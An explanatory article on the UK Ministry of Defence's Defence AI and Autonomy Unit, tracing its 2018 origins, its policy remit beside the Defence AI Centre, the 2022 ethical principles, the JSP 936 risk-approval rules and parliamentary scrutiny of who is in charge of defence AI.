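# The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit: origins, remit and place in the department

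## How the unit came to be set up, 2018 to 2021

The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU) is the team in the headquarters of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) that writes the department's policy and strategy on artificial intelligence (AI). The MOD created it in 2018 but did not publish a formal remit for it until June 2022, when it also published that of the unit's technical counterpart, the Defence AI Centre. Few public records of the unit's first four years exist, so its origin has to be traced from a few strategy papers, an Army acknowledgements page and parliamentary hearings held years later.

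### A small centre and four commands

Until ministers began to reorganise it in 2025, the MOD had a small Head Office in Whitehall and large organisations outside it that held most of the money. Ministers, senior civil servants and military chiefs set policy and direction from Head Office. A Permanent Secretary led the civil servants, with a Second Permanent Secretary next in rank. The Navy, Army and Air Force each had a command, and a fourth, Strategic Command, looked after capabilities that the three services share. Strategic Command was called Joint Forces Command until 2019. It became the Cyber and Specialist Operations Command on 1 July 2025, according to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025). The department also had specialist bodies such as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), its research agency.

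Under this delegated model, Head Office decided what the department wanted and what rules applied, while the commands and agencies held budgets, chose projects and delivered equipment. AI was handled the same way, and the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) states, "There is no single overall owner for AI in Defence". In 2017, a year before the DAU existed, the Royal Navy started Programme Nelson, a mixed team of military, civilian and industry staff who built AI applications for ships and headquarters on the Navy's own digital platform (Ministry of Defence, *Innovation in Defence*, November 2018).

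Paul Lincoln, then Second Permanent Secretary, told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee that the DAU was "a policy unit in head office" which reported to him, and that the delivery bodies were elsewhere. In a House of Lords hearing, he said he had "overall responsibility to Ministers" for carrying out the AI strategy.

A policy unit of this sort drafts rules for the rest of the department, works out the government's positions for Parliament and international talks, and briefs ministers before they decide. It does not buy drones or train algorithms, so its influence depends on whether the people who do those things follow what it writes. In the delegated model, those people had their own budgets and commanders.

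### AI and autonomy

The unit's name combines two overlapping ideas. The Ministry of Defence defines AI as a family of general-purpose technologies, any of which may let machines perform tasks that normally need human or biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn from data how to do them. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person. The British Army describes it as the characteristic that lets a system determine its own course of action, and says such a system most often uses AI.

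The MOD's 2022 strategy sets out autonomy as a spectrum with five steps:

1. Human operated: a person runs the system.
2. Operator assistance: the system helps that person.
3. Task autonomy: the operator starts a pre-set task and the system carries it out independently.
4. Conditional autonomy: the operator selects an action, and the system performs it under supervision and in specified conditions.
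5. Highly autonomous: the system makes independent decisions within goals that people have defined.

One machine can operate at more than one step of the autonomy scale. The MOD's nano-drones, most of which weigh under 200 grams, have an autopilot with two modes. In one, the operator controls the aircraft directly. In the other, the aircraft follows a predefined path, which looks like the third step but doesn't require software that learns from data. Software that helps to sort job applications, by contrast, may well be AI even if it leaves every decision to a recruiter. AI and autonomy are more closely linked towards the top of the scale. On the MOD's diagram, narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) begins at the third step and general AI appears only at the fifth, while robotics and data science span the whole scale.

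Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a policy review for a university research programme, argued that even a scale of this kind combines several factors that determine how autonomous a system is: the command relationship between operator and machine, the types of decision that people hand over, and the system's maturity and reliability. A mine-clearing robot and a missile could therefore sit at the same level but raise quite different policy problems. The unit's title covers both AI, which raises concerns about data, bias and unpredictable results in any office that uses it, and autonomy, which in weapons raises questions about the law of armed conflict and who was in control.

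### What is known about 2018

The only firm public statement about the unit's origin is in the 2022 strategy. In a passage on policy, process and legislation, the Ministry of Defence said that the DAU was created in 2018 "to help the department adopt these technologies at pace". It did not give the month or name the minister or official who took the decision.

No founding announcement has been found, nor has the name of the unit's first head, a staff number or a budget. An old parliamentary answer or departmental record may still hold some of these details. The Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) records that Chris Moore-Bick attended the December 2025 session of its AI Ethics Advisory Panel as both Head of Defence Science and Technology Policy and Head of the DAU.

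In January 2018 ministers opened the Modernising Defence Programme, a review of what the armed forces needed and how the MOD ran itself, and they published its conclusions in December. In May the MOD's doctrine centre issued a concept note on human-machine teaming, which combines people with robotic and AI systems in one force. Air Marshal Edward Stringer, a former director general of joint force development, later told a House of Commons committee that a programme called Information Advantage also began that year. No source links any of this work to the decision to set up the unit.

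In November the MOD responded to its Defence Innovation Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who had reviewed how the department took up new ideas. The panel wanted the department to put data at the top of its priorities and appoint a chief innovation officer with a seat at board level. The MOD agreed about data and promised a Director of Defence Innovation by early 2019, a less senior post than the panel had proposed. The response mentioned AI several times, including a hackathon that was one of 65 internal projects the MOD had funded over eighteen months. It did not mention an AI or autonomy unit, which is a little odd in a paper about new posts and structures, written near the end of the year in which the unit supposedly began. Perhaps the MOD thought a few officials drafting policy did not belong in a response about funding and procurement, or perhaps the unit had barely started.

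### The argument over "autonomous"

The 2018 event closest to the unit's subject was a dispute over the definition of an autonomous system. In 2017 the MOD had issued doctrine on unmanned aircraft that required such a system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent". Under that definition, a weapon that searched an area and picked out its own target would not count as autonomous unless it also understood what its commander was trying to achieve. So when ministers promised that the UK would not develop autonomous weapons, they were ruling out only machines that nobody could build at the time.

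The House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee objected to the MOD's definition of an autonomous system in its report of 16 April 2018. It recommended that the government make the definition the same as, or close to, the one used elsewhere, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. The committee set a deadline of December 2018, according to UNA-UK, a campaign group that supports the United Nations and opposes autonomous weapons. The government replied in June that the MOD had "no plans to change the definition of an autonomous system".

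UNA-UK argued that such a high threshold would permit an unacceptable degree of autonomy in weapons before the UK's definition applied. It also found the refusal surprising, because the doctrine itself acknowledged that other countries and industry used the term differently. Ministers answered that the UN talks on autonomous weapons had yet to agree on any definition. This was true, and it is a fair reason for not copying someone else's wording, but a weaker one for keeping a definition so far from the others on offer. The MOD has since withdrawn the doctrine, as Watts told a later Lords inquiry in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*.

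It is unclear whether the quarrel had anything to do with the DAU, or even which came first, since the month of the unit's creation is unknown. The episode shows the kind of problem that no part of the MOD was clearly responsible for. A phrase in a manual about drones had become the country's position on a contested class of weapons, and the department ended up defending it to Parliament.

### Policy before the technology

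The MOD gave its fullest explanation of why it wanted such a unit in its *Science and Technology Strategy 2020*, issued that October by Angela McLean, then the department's Chief Scientific Adviser. One of the strategy's themes is "anticipatory policy making", which means resolving the policy issues a technology raises, including moral, ethical, legal, industrial and international ones, before the technology matures. The MOD feared that Britain could do the research, build the system and still lose the advantage because nobody had decided whether and how the forces might use it.

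Before a commander relies on software to recommend courses of action in an operation, for example, somebody has to decide which decisions the commander may hand over, whether the software may use intelligence from allies, who owns the improvements a contractor makes with military data, and who answers for a mistake. The MOD's 2022 strategy raises several of these points, including intelligence law, information-sharing permissions, intellectual property and the delegation of command and control. If nobody settles them before the software is ready, its use is delayed or each command makes its own rule, which is a risk in a department where four commands run their own projects. A central team that starts early is one way to avoid these problems.

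The weakness of this approach is that officials who write a rule before a technology exists have to guess what the technology will be like. The 2017 definition of autonomy was an early rule of this kind, and critics complained that it described an imaginary machine and did not cover the ones engineers were building.

The Ministry of Defence presented the unit as a first product of this approach. It wrote in 2020 that, while building up its science and technology policy function, it had set up a "Defence Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy Unit" to deal with part of this policy work. It would also publish an AI and autonomy strategy "to help the department adopt these technologies at pace". The same words were used in 2022 to describe the unit's purpose, but in the 2020 text they most naturally describe the planned strategy, while the unit had the narrower job of dealing with policy problems.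 Somebody may simply have reused the phrase. The 2020 text, though written two years after the unit was set up, seems the closer guide to its original task, and the 2022 sentence is better evidence for the date than for the founders' intentions.

It is also the best evidence that the unit sat with the officials who made science and technology policy. The United Nations (2019) list of participants at that year's Geneva talks on autonomous weapons is consistent with this, as it includes two strategy and policy officials from "Defence Science and Technology" in the British delegation. The delegation also had two Dstl scientists and two lieutenant colonels, one from the MOD's arms control centre and one in a legal post at its doctrine centre. None of them is listed under the unit's name, so the list cannot show that the two policy officials worked for it. Moore-Bick's double post in 2025 suggests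 that the link with science policy lasted.

Two years after the DAU was created, another team was still answering for the department on autonomous weapons, the most disputed use of autonomy. When UNA-UK wrote to the Defence Secretary about them in November 2020, the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre replied that policy had not changed, that the department's weapons would always be under human control, and that a binding treaty that hampered legitimate development would be counterproductive (Ministry of Defence, 2021).

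Around the same time, the MOD began developing ethical principles for military AI with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body. They consulted more than 100 people from AI, defence and military ethics, including some critics of defence, and ran anticipatory policy-making workshops in which experts imagined future military uses of AI and tested how government might respond. CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) refers to its partner only as "the MoD" and does not show what part the DAU played in this early work.

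### An earlier name?

The abbreviation DAU is shorter than "Defence AI and Autonomy Unit" would suggest, since the MOD keeps both letters of "AI" when it shortens "Defence AI Centre" to DAIC. The initials do fit "Defence Autonomy Unit", and the British Army's *Approach to Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (January 2022) thanks a body of that name for comments on the draft, in a list that also includes Dstl and the doctrine centre.

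The long name, Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, was already in the science strategy of October 2020, fifteen months before the Army's paper used the shorter "Defence Autonomy Unit". The Army's text cannot be a much older draft that came out late, since it is presented as following the Integrated Review, the government's security and defence review of March 2021. The short name was by then either a leftover or a convenient abbreviation. If it was a leftover, the MOD may have set up a Defence Autonomy Unit in 2018, then added AI to the title and kept the old initials. Outside writers have used both names for what is clearly one body, which fits either explanation.

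The unit may have begun as the "Defence Autonomy Unit", but this is an inference based mostly on three initials. No use of that name from 2018 or 2019 has been found, and no source confirms a change of name.

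## The 2022 strategy and the split between policy and delivery

The MOD gave the unit its first published remit on 15 June 2022, in the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The DAU was to set policy on AI, the Defence AI Centre (DAIC) was to be the focal point for research and technical matters, and the two were to jointly manage "strategic coherence", which roughly means keeping many separate projects working towards the same aims. The MOD described these roles in several short passages and a one-page diagram at the back, and the passages do not entirely agree with one another.

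### The unit's remit

The Ministry of Defence made the DAU responsible, on behalf of the Second Permanent Secretary, for "defining and overseeing strategic policy frameworks" on the development, adoption and use of AI. It gave ethical approaches, risk thresholds and cross-cutting issues as examples. It published the ethical approach that same month as a separate set of principles. A risk threshold usually means the point at which someone more senior must accept a risk or the work must stop. Cross-cutting issues are those that no single command can settle, such as personnel rules. The MOD wanted AI to speed up recruitment, but would have to update its policies before staff could use it effectively and fairly.

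The MOD also promised to strengthen the unit as its "focal point for AI-related policy and strategic coherence". Policy officials elsewhere in the department were to work with the unit to bring their rules into line with the strategy, but this duty was fairly weak. The passages on governance give the unit no budget for projects and no veto over them, and the bodies that already regulated safety and accredited secure systems largely kept their powers. A separate task force on "Operational AI" would deal with policy problems in military operations and intelligence, perhaps the hardest part of the subject, but the MOD did not say who would run it.

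The Second Permanent Secretary and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, were responsible for making people comply. Every command, major budget holder and head of function had six months to submit a formal response to the strategy, which the two would scrutinise and agree. They would also own the implementation plan and review progress each year through the Defence Technology and Innovation Board, which they co-chaired. After two years, around June 2024, the DAU would lead a refresh of the strategy, overseen by the board. The unit therefore had only indirect influence over the commands, through a superior who could challenge their commanders.

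### The Defence AI Centre

Ministers announced the centre well before they explained it. Prime Minister Boris Johnson's *PM statement to the House on the Integrated Review*, delivered on 19 November 2020, mentioned it in half a sentence, alongside a new RAF Space Command. Trevor Taylor, a research fellow at the defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), could not tell whether Downing Street or the MOD had driven the idea, or which department would house the centre. In *Unpacking the UK's Newly Announced Centre on Artificial Intelligence*, he suggested that the government might have announced it without thinking through many of the details.

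The UK Government's defence command paper of March 2021 described a "Defence Centre for Artificial Intelligence" that would develop common platforms and toolkits, test new capabilities and deliver solutions on a large scale. In a speech that year, reported by The Stack, General Sir Patrick Sanders, then head of Strategic Command, said his command's work on AI would begin with establishing the centre in 2021. The centre started a little late, reaching initial operating capability, the MOD's term for a first working version, in April 2022. Defence Digital's blog post *The Defence AI Centre* (2022) announced on 31 July that it was operational. One chapter of the June strategy gives the April date, but a later chapter lists reaching that milestone among the MOD's immediate priorities, probably because nobody updated it.

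The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre describes its three functions as champion, enable and innovate. Its staff champion AI by promoting it and helping others in the department understand it. They enable other teams by providing common services, good practice and expert help, so that each command doesn't have to build everything itself. They innovate by developing projects and scaling them up. Under the strategy, the centre is a delivery agent for work that is strategic, joint or too broad for one command. Defence Digital reported that teams at a "show and tell" in May 2022 presented work on uncrewed ground vehicles, language software for defence problems and drones that could navigate more covertly towards a target.

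Defence Digital, Dstl and the Future Capability Group of Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S) lead the centre together. Defence Digital, the MOD's information technology organisation, was part of Strategic Command. Dstl contributed scientists from its cyber and information systems division, and DE&S is the department's procurement body. Air Commodore David Rowland was the centre's first chief, and from April 2023 Hugh Woodward, from the procurement side, headed its headquarters and strategy team, according to DE&S's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre*. This arrangement can draw on scientists, software engineers and buyers without creating a new agency, but the chief has to satisfy three parent organisations.

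The MOD gave the centre several documents to write, including a technical strategy to set standards and assurance requirements, a practitioner's handbook to advise project teams, and a playbook to show industry where the MOD might use AI. The centre would also house a Head of AI Profession, in charge of a skills framework for the whole department. The MOD published *The Defence AI Playbook* in January 2024. Its eight case studies include software that flags objects of interest in satellite images and a tool, inspired by music recognition apps, that identifies the likely source of a radio signal.

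### Dstl and Strategic Command

The 2022 strategy sorts technology by maturity. "AI Now" covers methods that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) can use quickly with little or no adaptation, and "AI Next" covers research that may lead to new military capabilities. Dstl led the "AI Next" demonstrators. The MOD expected to run most of this work centrally, at least at first, because the technical and policy risks were higher.

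One of Dstl's projects took almost ten years to reach a ship. In a NATO exercise in 2021, Dstl and its industry partners tested AI in the command spaces of a destroyer and a frigate against a supersonic missile threat. The software was designed to detect the threat earlier and recommend options to the crew, according to Dstl's *AI and data science*. Dstl also invested in university research. In 2022 it launched an AI Research Centre for Defence with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, and expected the centre to create at least five to eight academic posts. Dstl led early research and was also a partner in the DAIC, which was meant to help bring the results into service.

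Strategic Command's position was more complicated. Its main task was to integrate AI across sea, land, air, space and cyberspace, the five domains in which the forces fight. For example, if Army software needs to read images from an RAF drone, somebody has to make sure the two systems work together. The command also contained Defence Digital, and so part of the DAIC. Taylor pointed out in his RUSI commentary that the MOD's Chief Information Officer, who was responsible for common networks and tools, was based at Corsham in Wiltshire as part of Strategic Command, not in Head Office.

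Head Office and Strategic Command also shared the ethics work. Head Office would lead on the overall policy and process for responsible AI, while Strategic Command would lead more detailed work with military practitioners and operators. Presumably, Head Office would write a principle about human responsibility, for example, and Strategic Command would work out with operators what it required of them.

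### Who pays for the projects

Most AI projects did not belong to any of these bodies. Under the delegated model, the MOD expected equipment programmes and individual Top Level Budgets (the large organisations among which it divides its money) to be responsible for most of the delivery, though Head Office could direct a few strategic programmes. More than 200 AI-related research and development programmes were already under way across defence.

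The Navy had its own AI team, the Naval AI Cell. According to the Accelerated Capability Environment's *Proving the value of the Royal Navy's AI roadmap*, an initial phase of the cell's work identified six priority areas, and a government unit that specialises in exploratory projects then examined two of them for the Navy, predictive maintenance and defence against drones.

The table shows how the MOD divided the work in 2022.

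| Body | What it decides | What it produces | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAU | Policy frameworks, including ethical approaches and risk thresholds | AI policy and strategy, including the planned refresh | The Second Permanent Secretary |
| DAIC | Technical standards and common tools | Handbooks, shared services and some joint projects | Defence Digital, Dstl and DE&S, which lead it together |
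| Dstl | How to pursue early research | Research, demonstrators and scientific advice | Defence ministers, as an agency of the MOD |
| Strategic Command | How AI systems fit together across the five domains | Digital infrastructure, and detailed work with military users on responsible AI | For its AI plans, the Second Permanent Secretary and the Vice Chief |
| The services and other budget holders | What to buy or build, and with what money | Most AI projects | For their AI plans, the Second Permanent Secretary and the Vice Chief |

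### An illustration: a maintenance tool for the Wildcat

The following example is an illustration of the 2022 allocation and not a case history. Suppose that Navy engineers want software that reads the maintenance records of the Wildcat, a helicopter that flies from frigates and destroyers, and predicts which parts will fail. Their questions would go to different places:

- Is the tool worth the money, and which aircraft should get it first? The Navy decides, and DE&S can handle the contract.
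- Which data formats, cloud services and tests should the team use? The DAIC provides guidance and, where it can, the services themselves.
- What if the records are too thin for any existing method? That is a research problem, and Dstl is the natural place to take it.
- Should the predictions feed into the plans of a joint headquarters? Strategic Command deals with how the tool connects to other systems.
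- May engineers inspect a part less often because the software predicts that it will last? The existing safety authorities decide, as they did before.
- How much risk may anyone in the MOD accept on the advice of software like this, and who answers for a mistake? The DAU writes the general rule and the Navy applies it.

The DAU is involved only in the last question, and even then it does not need to examine the helicopter. It would be more involved if the software chose targets, because ministers would then need a position they could defend in Parliament and abroad.

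The Navy has a real tool of this kind, called Motherlode. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI set to revolutionise military engineering capabilities*, 1710 Naval Air Squadron, a DE&S team and Navy engineers added AI to it, and they showed it to a minister at the Yeovilton air station in autumn 2023. A witness who had seen AI-assisted maintenance at Yeovilton told a UK parliamentary committee that it kept more Wildcat helicopters available from the same fleet, but gave no figure.

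A rebuilt version followed in February 2026. According to the Royal Navy's *AI tool to support Fleet Air Arm engineers in maintaining frontline aircraft* (2026), it identifies parts likely to fail before a deployment and maintenance tasks that have found no faults and that engineers could safely do less often. The project had begun in one service and spread to the others. The tool already covered Merlin, Wildcat, Apache and Chinook helicopters, and the Navy planned to add three types of RAF aircraft during the year. Neither announcement mentions the DAU or the DAIC, which fits the delegated model, although a press release about helicopter parts would be unlikely to mention a policy unit anyway.

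### Where policy and delivery overlap

*Written evidence submitted by RAND Europe*, a research institute's submission by Jouan, Palicka and Black, described the DAU as "policy-focused" and the DAIC as "delivery-focused". These labels fairly summarise what each body mostly did, but the strategy's own wording separates the two roles less neatly.

Responsibility for coherence was the least clearly divided. The DAU and the DAIC managed strategic coherence together, the DAIC was also the "technical coherence authority", and the Chief Information Officer was responsible for digital coherence. In one section of the strategy, Head Office ensures the overall "programmatic coherence" of AI work, and in the next the MOD manages it through the DAIC. An official who found two commands paying for the same software could reasonably have taken the problem to any of them.

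Both bodies also had the job of promoting AI, so neither was a neutral judge of it. The DAIC's first function was to champion AI, and the DAU's stated purpose was to speed up its adoption.

The most important overlap between the DAU and the DAIC is in setting rules. The DAIC's technical strategy was to contain standards and assurance requirements that "must be applied" to defence AI projects, and a requirement that project teams must follow is in effect policy. The DAIC was also to write risk assurance frameworks for different military settings, while the DAU set risk thresholds, and the frameworks and thresholds depend on each other. If the DAU decides that software may guide a vehicle only when the risk of a collision is very low, somebody still has to decide how to measure that risk, on what ground and in what weather, and those choices can make the rule strict or lenient.

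The MOD seems to have recognised this for testing, where it gave Head Office, the DAIC, DE&S and the Defence Safety Authority the joint job of building a framework to test, certify and regulate AI. Technical staff at Dstl also helped to form the MOD's internal guidance on good ethical practice. One pilot in the 2024 playbook gave staff access to large language models and aimed to work out and share the policy, security and assurance guidelines for using them on MOD systems. The people running the pilot were therefore helping to write the rules for it, although they probably also understood it best.

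### The case for and against separate bodies

The best reason to separate policy from delivery is that people who deliver projects have an incentive to read the rules generously. If the DAIC had both written the ethical policy and built the software, it would have been judging its own work. The government also needs one position on matters such as autonomous weapons, and a small team close to ministers and lawyers can maintain it more easily than engineers spread across three organisations. The MOD wanted the DAIC to have "policy freedoms" to work like a technology company, which would not suit a unit that drafts answers for Parliament.

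The separation only partly protected the unit's independence, because the Second Permanent Secretary, for whom the DAU worked, was also in charge of driving AI adoption across the department. Although the unit was at some distance from the project teams, it was still exposed to the pressure to get AI into use.

Before the MOD settled on this arrangement, Taylor had argued for a different one in his RUSI commentary. He wanted the new centre to lead the country's debates on the ethics, regulation and management of AI in defence, as well as promote the technology, improve data and provide common tools. The people who set the rules would then have worked alongside those who knew what the software could do. The MOD's 2017 definition of autonomy is an example of what can go wrong when the two groups are too far apart. A single centre would also have given outsiders one place to take questions,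 and MPs were still asking in 2024 who was in charge of defence AI.

Jouan and colleagues identified a different gap, between technical knowledge of AI, which was mostly in Dstl and the DAIC, and the power to decide what equipment had to do, which belonged to the Senior Responsible Owners in the commands, the officials who answer for individual programmes. The MOD's equipment plan for 2022 to 2032 did not mention AI, although it included many systems that would rely on it. They saw some merit in this omission, which might show that the department was treating AI as part of everything it did, but it also left companies with little idea of what the MOD wanted to buy. They recommended that programme owners write AI into their requirements with direct help from the experts, and that Strategic Command do more to keep the services' programmes consistent.

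This seems the more serious problem. Merging the DAU and the DAIC would have removed some duplication and perhaps produced better rules, but the merged body would still have had to persuade commanders who controlled their own budgets. Taylor made a similar point in 2020, when he warned that budget holders might not understand what AI could offer or respond to it wisely.

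## Writing the rules and answering to Parliament, 2022 to 2025

The DAU had no project budget or veto, so it had to influence the commands mostly through written policy. The MOD issued two main documents of this kind, a statement of ethical principles in June 2022 and a directive in November 2024 that turned the principles into requirements. The unit's role in the directive is fairly clear, but its role in the principles is harder to establish.

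### The five principles

The principles appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement that accompanied the AI strategy. They cover everything from office software to weapons:

- Human-centricity: teams must assess how a system will affect people, for better and worse, throughout its life. Those people include civilians and the targets of an attack as well as MOD staff.
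- Responsibility: particular people must answer for what a system does, and it must be clear how they control it.
- Understanding: people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their own role. An operator may need to know when it is likely to fail, for example, but not how engineers trained it.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must look for unfair bias and unintended harm and reduce them, including when the system learns or moves to a new use.
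- Reliability: the system must demonstrably be reliable, robust and secure.

None of these prohibits a particular use of AI. The MOD compared AI to electricity, where planners of a large system first decide what it should do and then make it safe through design and manufacture. It likewise preferred not to reject ideas that were "still on the drawing board". This avoids bans that new technology soon makes obsolete, but someone must then judge the ethics of each project, and that person may well want it to succeed.

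The MOD required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could supervise the weapon in real time or only set its limits in advance. The MOD gave the example of a ship whose defences against hypersonic weapons may have to fire faster than a human could react. It added that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

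In the Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, gave MPs the example of Phalanx, a naval gun that can fire at incoming munitions by itself. He considered the human involvement sufficient because people set the gun's parameters and switch it on. The phrase is flexible enough to cover very different weapons, as the MOD intended, but it gives outsiders little basis for assessing any one of them.

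### Who wrote the principles

The MOD did not name an author. CDEI, the advisory body that developed the principles with the department, also helped create the AI Ethics Advisory Panel and planned to help the MOD put the principles into practice. Its summary of the principles, published on the same day as the MOD's statement, has a stricter version of the fifth principle. Systems had to be "demonstrably safe" as well as reliable, and had to be regularly monitored, audited and evaluated. The MOD's one-sentence version leaves out both points, although its explanatory text requires regular review and testing. CDEI may have been using an earlier draft.

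The Ministry of Defence said the DAU's role was to support the Second Permanent Secretary on policy development. It also described the unit as part of Defence Science and Technology, confirming that it sat there in 2022. The unit's officials probably did much of the drafting, but nothing published proves it. There is even less reason to attribute the weapons policy to the unit, since another team answered for the department on that subject in 2020.

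### The advisory panel

The MOD set up the AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to advise the Second Permanent Secretary, who chaired it. The panel had no formal power to make decisions. In June 2022 it had 15 members, five of them senior MOD officials or officers. The others included an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems, several academics, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for tighter controls on weapons. By then the panel had met three times and commented on the draft principles, but it had taken no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety.

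The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee criticised this arrangement in December 2023. The MOD had claimed that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee had not found this to be the case. It wanted the MOD to publish the panel's minutes and membership and to extend the panel's remit to autonomous weapons. It also asked for enough information and parliamentary time to examine AI policy.

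In the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), ministers accepted that they had "more to do" on transparency and promised to publish the minutes of the panel's first six meetings. They said they would share suitable information about classified programmes with Parliament through appropriate channels. They also replied that the panel's remit already covered autonomous weapons. That may have been formally true, but the panel had not worked on the subject when the MOD wrote its 2022 policy. Ministers called the panel independent, which is an overstatement because its chair is the official it advises.

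The panel also discussed the directive that was to follow the principles. In May 2024 officials told members they wanted advice on putting it into practice, not comments on the text at that point, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, which were among the first to apply the directive, were to brief the panel. In September the panel considered a set of cards to help project teams discuss ethics. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) record that members agreed neither the cards nor the principles should become a box-ticking exercise.

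### From principles to requirements

The directive is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Ministers had promised it for early 2024, but the MOD published Part 1 in November. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. The rules cover software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that suggest courses of action to commanders, and language models for human resources work. They exclude public search engines, predictive text on phones and common office assistants whose output carries little risk.

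A project team must assess the ethical risks at the start and again whenever the project changes enough to affect them. The team rates each use of AI by how likely harm is and how serious it would be, and the rating determines who must approve that use.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committees that approve military requirements and investments |
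| Moderate or minor | The command or other large budget holder, which may delegate the decision |

A cheap project can therefore go to ministers if the ethical risk is high enough. But the rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so a team that overestimates its safeguards can give its project a low rating and keep the decision within its own organisation.

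The MOD gives special attention to AI with "kinetic effects", which broadly means weapons, and to AI that is novel or contentious. When any project's ethical risk is high enough to concern the department's most senior leaders, the project team must refer it to the DAU and notify the DAIC. The unit had no such formal referral process in 2022. It can advise the people who approve projects, but still has no power to approve them itself.

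The Navy would probably rate the ethical risk of the imaginary Wildcat maintenance tool as minor or moderate and approve the tool without involving the DAU. If engineers adapted the same methods to choose targets for a missile, the project would need special attention and might well go to the Second Permanent Secretary.

Each large organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) to make sure it has proper checks on its AI projects. All AI projects must identify their RAISO, and the leaders of medium- and high-risk projects must tell that officer about their work. The approval scale has no "medium" or "high" rating, so project leaders must work out for themselves which ratings count. The RAISO must make sure someone identifies and manages the risks when ethics conflicts with military effectiveness. If a system passes from a research body to a command, the command's RAISO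 must understand and accept the risk of using it. RAISOs must also satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy.

Each organisation must send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check. JSP 936 makes the organisation's executive board responsible for this and does not specifically require the RAISO's signature, but the MOD later described the RAISO as the person who submits the statement.

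### What the unit did for JSP 936

The Director General for Delivery and Strategy, a post held by Alison Stevenson when JSP 936 was published, owns the document. The DAU and the DAIC manage it together. The DAU handles questions about policy, while the DAIC provides technical guidance and coordinates training requirements. The Ministry of Defence made the DAU responsible for AI policy "in relation to ethics", and teams must consult it before communicating publicly about ethically sensitive work. The evidence that the unit wrote material itself is clearest for some of the working guidance. It produced early versions of the advice on ethical risk reviews, along with ways to track risks and a set of questions for each stage of a project.

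The MOD also revised its description of autonomy. The 2017 description required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent". Under JSP 936, a system only has to be able to act on high-level goals that people set and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight, which many more machines could do. The new description applies to the directive and is not an official definition of autonomous weapons, which ministers had refused to adopt that February.

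The MOD admitted that much of JSP 936 was an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were unfinished. Organisations that could not yet comply were to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The MOD intended to develop Part 2, the detailed guidance, during 2024. That guidance includes the ethical risk toolkit, which is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, an undated page accompanying a set of AI ethics cards made with Dstl. Outsiders can therefore read the approval levels but not the full method teams use to decide which one applies.

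The DAIC has since published the practitioner's handbook that the 2022 strategy promised. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook is organised around the life of an AI system and indicates how the MOD expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it. Its publication by the DAIC fits the original division of work quite well.

### The first report from the responsible officers

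In October 2025 the MOD published its first findings from the new system in *Laying the Groundwork*, which summarises the annual statements and lists 17 organisations with a RAISO. They include the three services, Dstl, the MOD's police force and Sheffield Forgemasters, a state-owned steelmaker. The MOD did not say how many of the 17 had submitted a statement.

It judged its use of responsible AI practices to be at a "formative stage". Most organisations included AI in their strategies to some extent, and more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Several wanted to become models for the others, and a minority said they were not yet using AI. Some had adapted the central assurance framework to their own work so project teams could build in the checks from the start.

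In all the statements, the most significant problem was a shortage of people with the right skills and experience. Organisations needed to recruit AI specialists, train some existing staff to a high level and teach everyone else the basics. Many RAISOs also lacked staff of their own. Some relied on technical experts who helped alongside their main jobs. This had worked for a few projects but would be harder to sustain as the number of projects grew. The MOD favoured dedicated teams, particularly in the larger organisations, and working-level officers who could report incidents and pass on guidance. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, because suppliers varied in quality and some parts of the department did not know enough to judge what they were buying.

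These findings are plausible, partly because some are unflattering, but they are the department's assessment of itself. Each organisation described its own work, and the MOD summarised the statements, with short quotations only from the Army and the MOD's procurement body. The department gave no figures for AI systems in use, their risk ratings, referrals to the DAU or stopped projects. Without such figures, readers cannot check its conclusion that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. It also promised that the DAU and the DAIC would help carry out the report's recommendations, but did not list those recommendations.

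### "Who is in charge of all of this?"

On 19 March 2024, before the MOD published JSP 936, the chair of the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee, Emma Lewell-Buck, named the DAU, the DAIC and five other bodies involved in AI. She said witnesses had described a "say-do gap" between the MOD's rhetoric and reality, then asked who was in charge, and whether it was the DAU or Strategic Command.

Cartlidge replied that the Defence Secretary was ultimately responsible and that Paul Lincoln, the Second Permanent Secretary, was responsible day to day. Lincoln placed the DAU, as a policy unit, under himself, and the delivery organisations under Lieutenant General Rob Magowan, the Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff for military capability.

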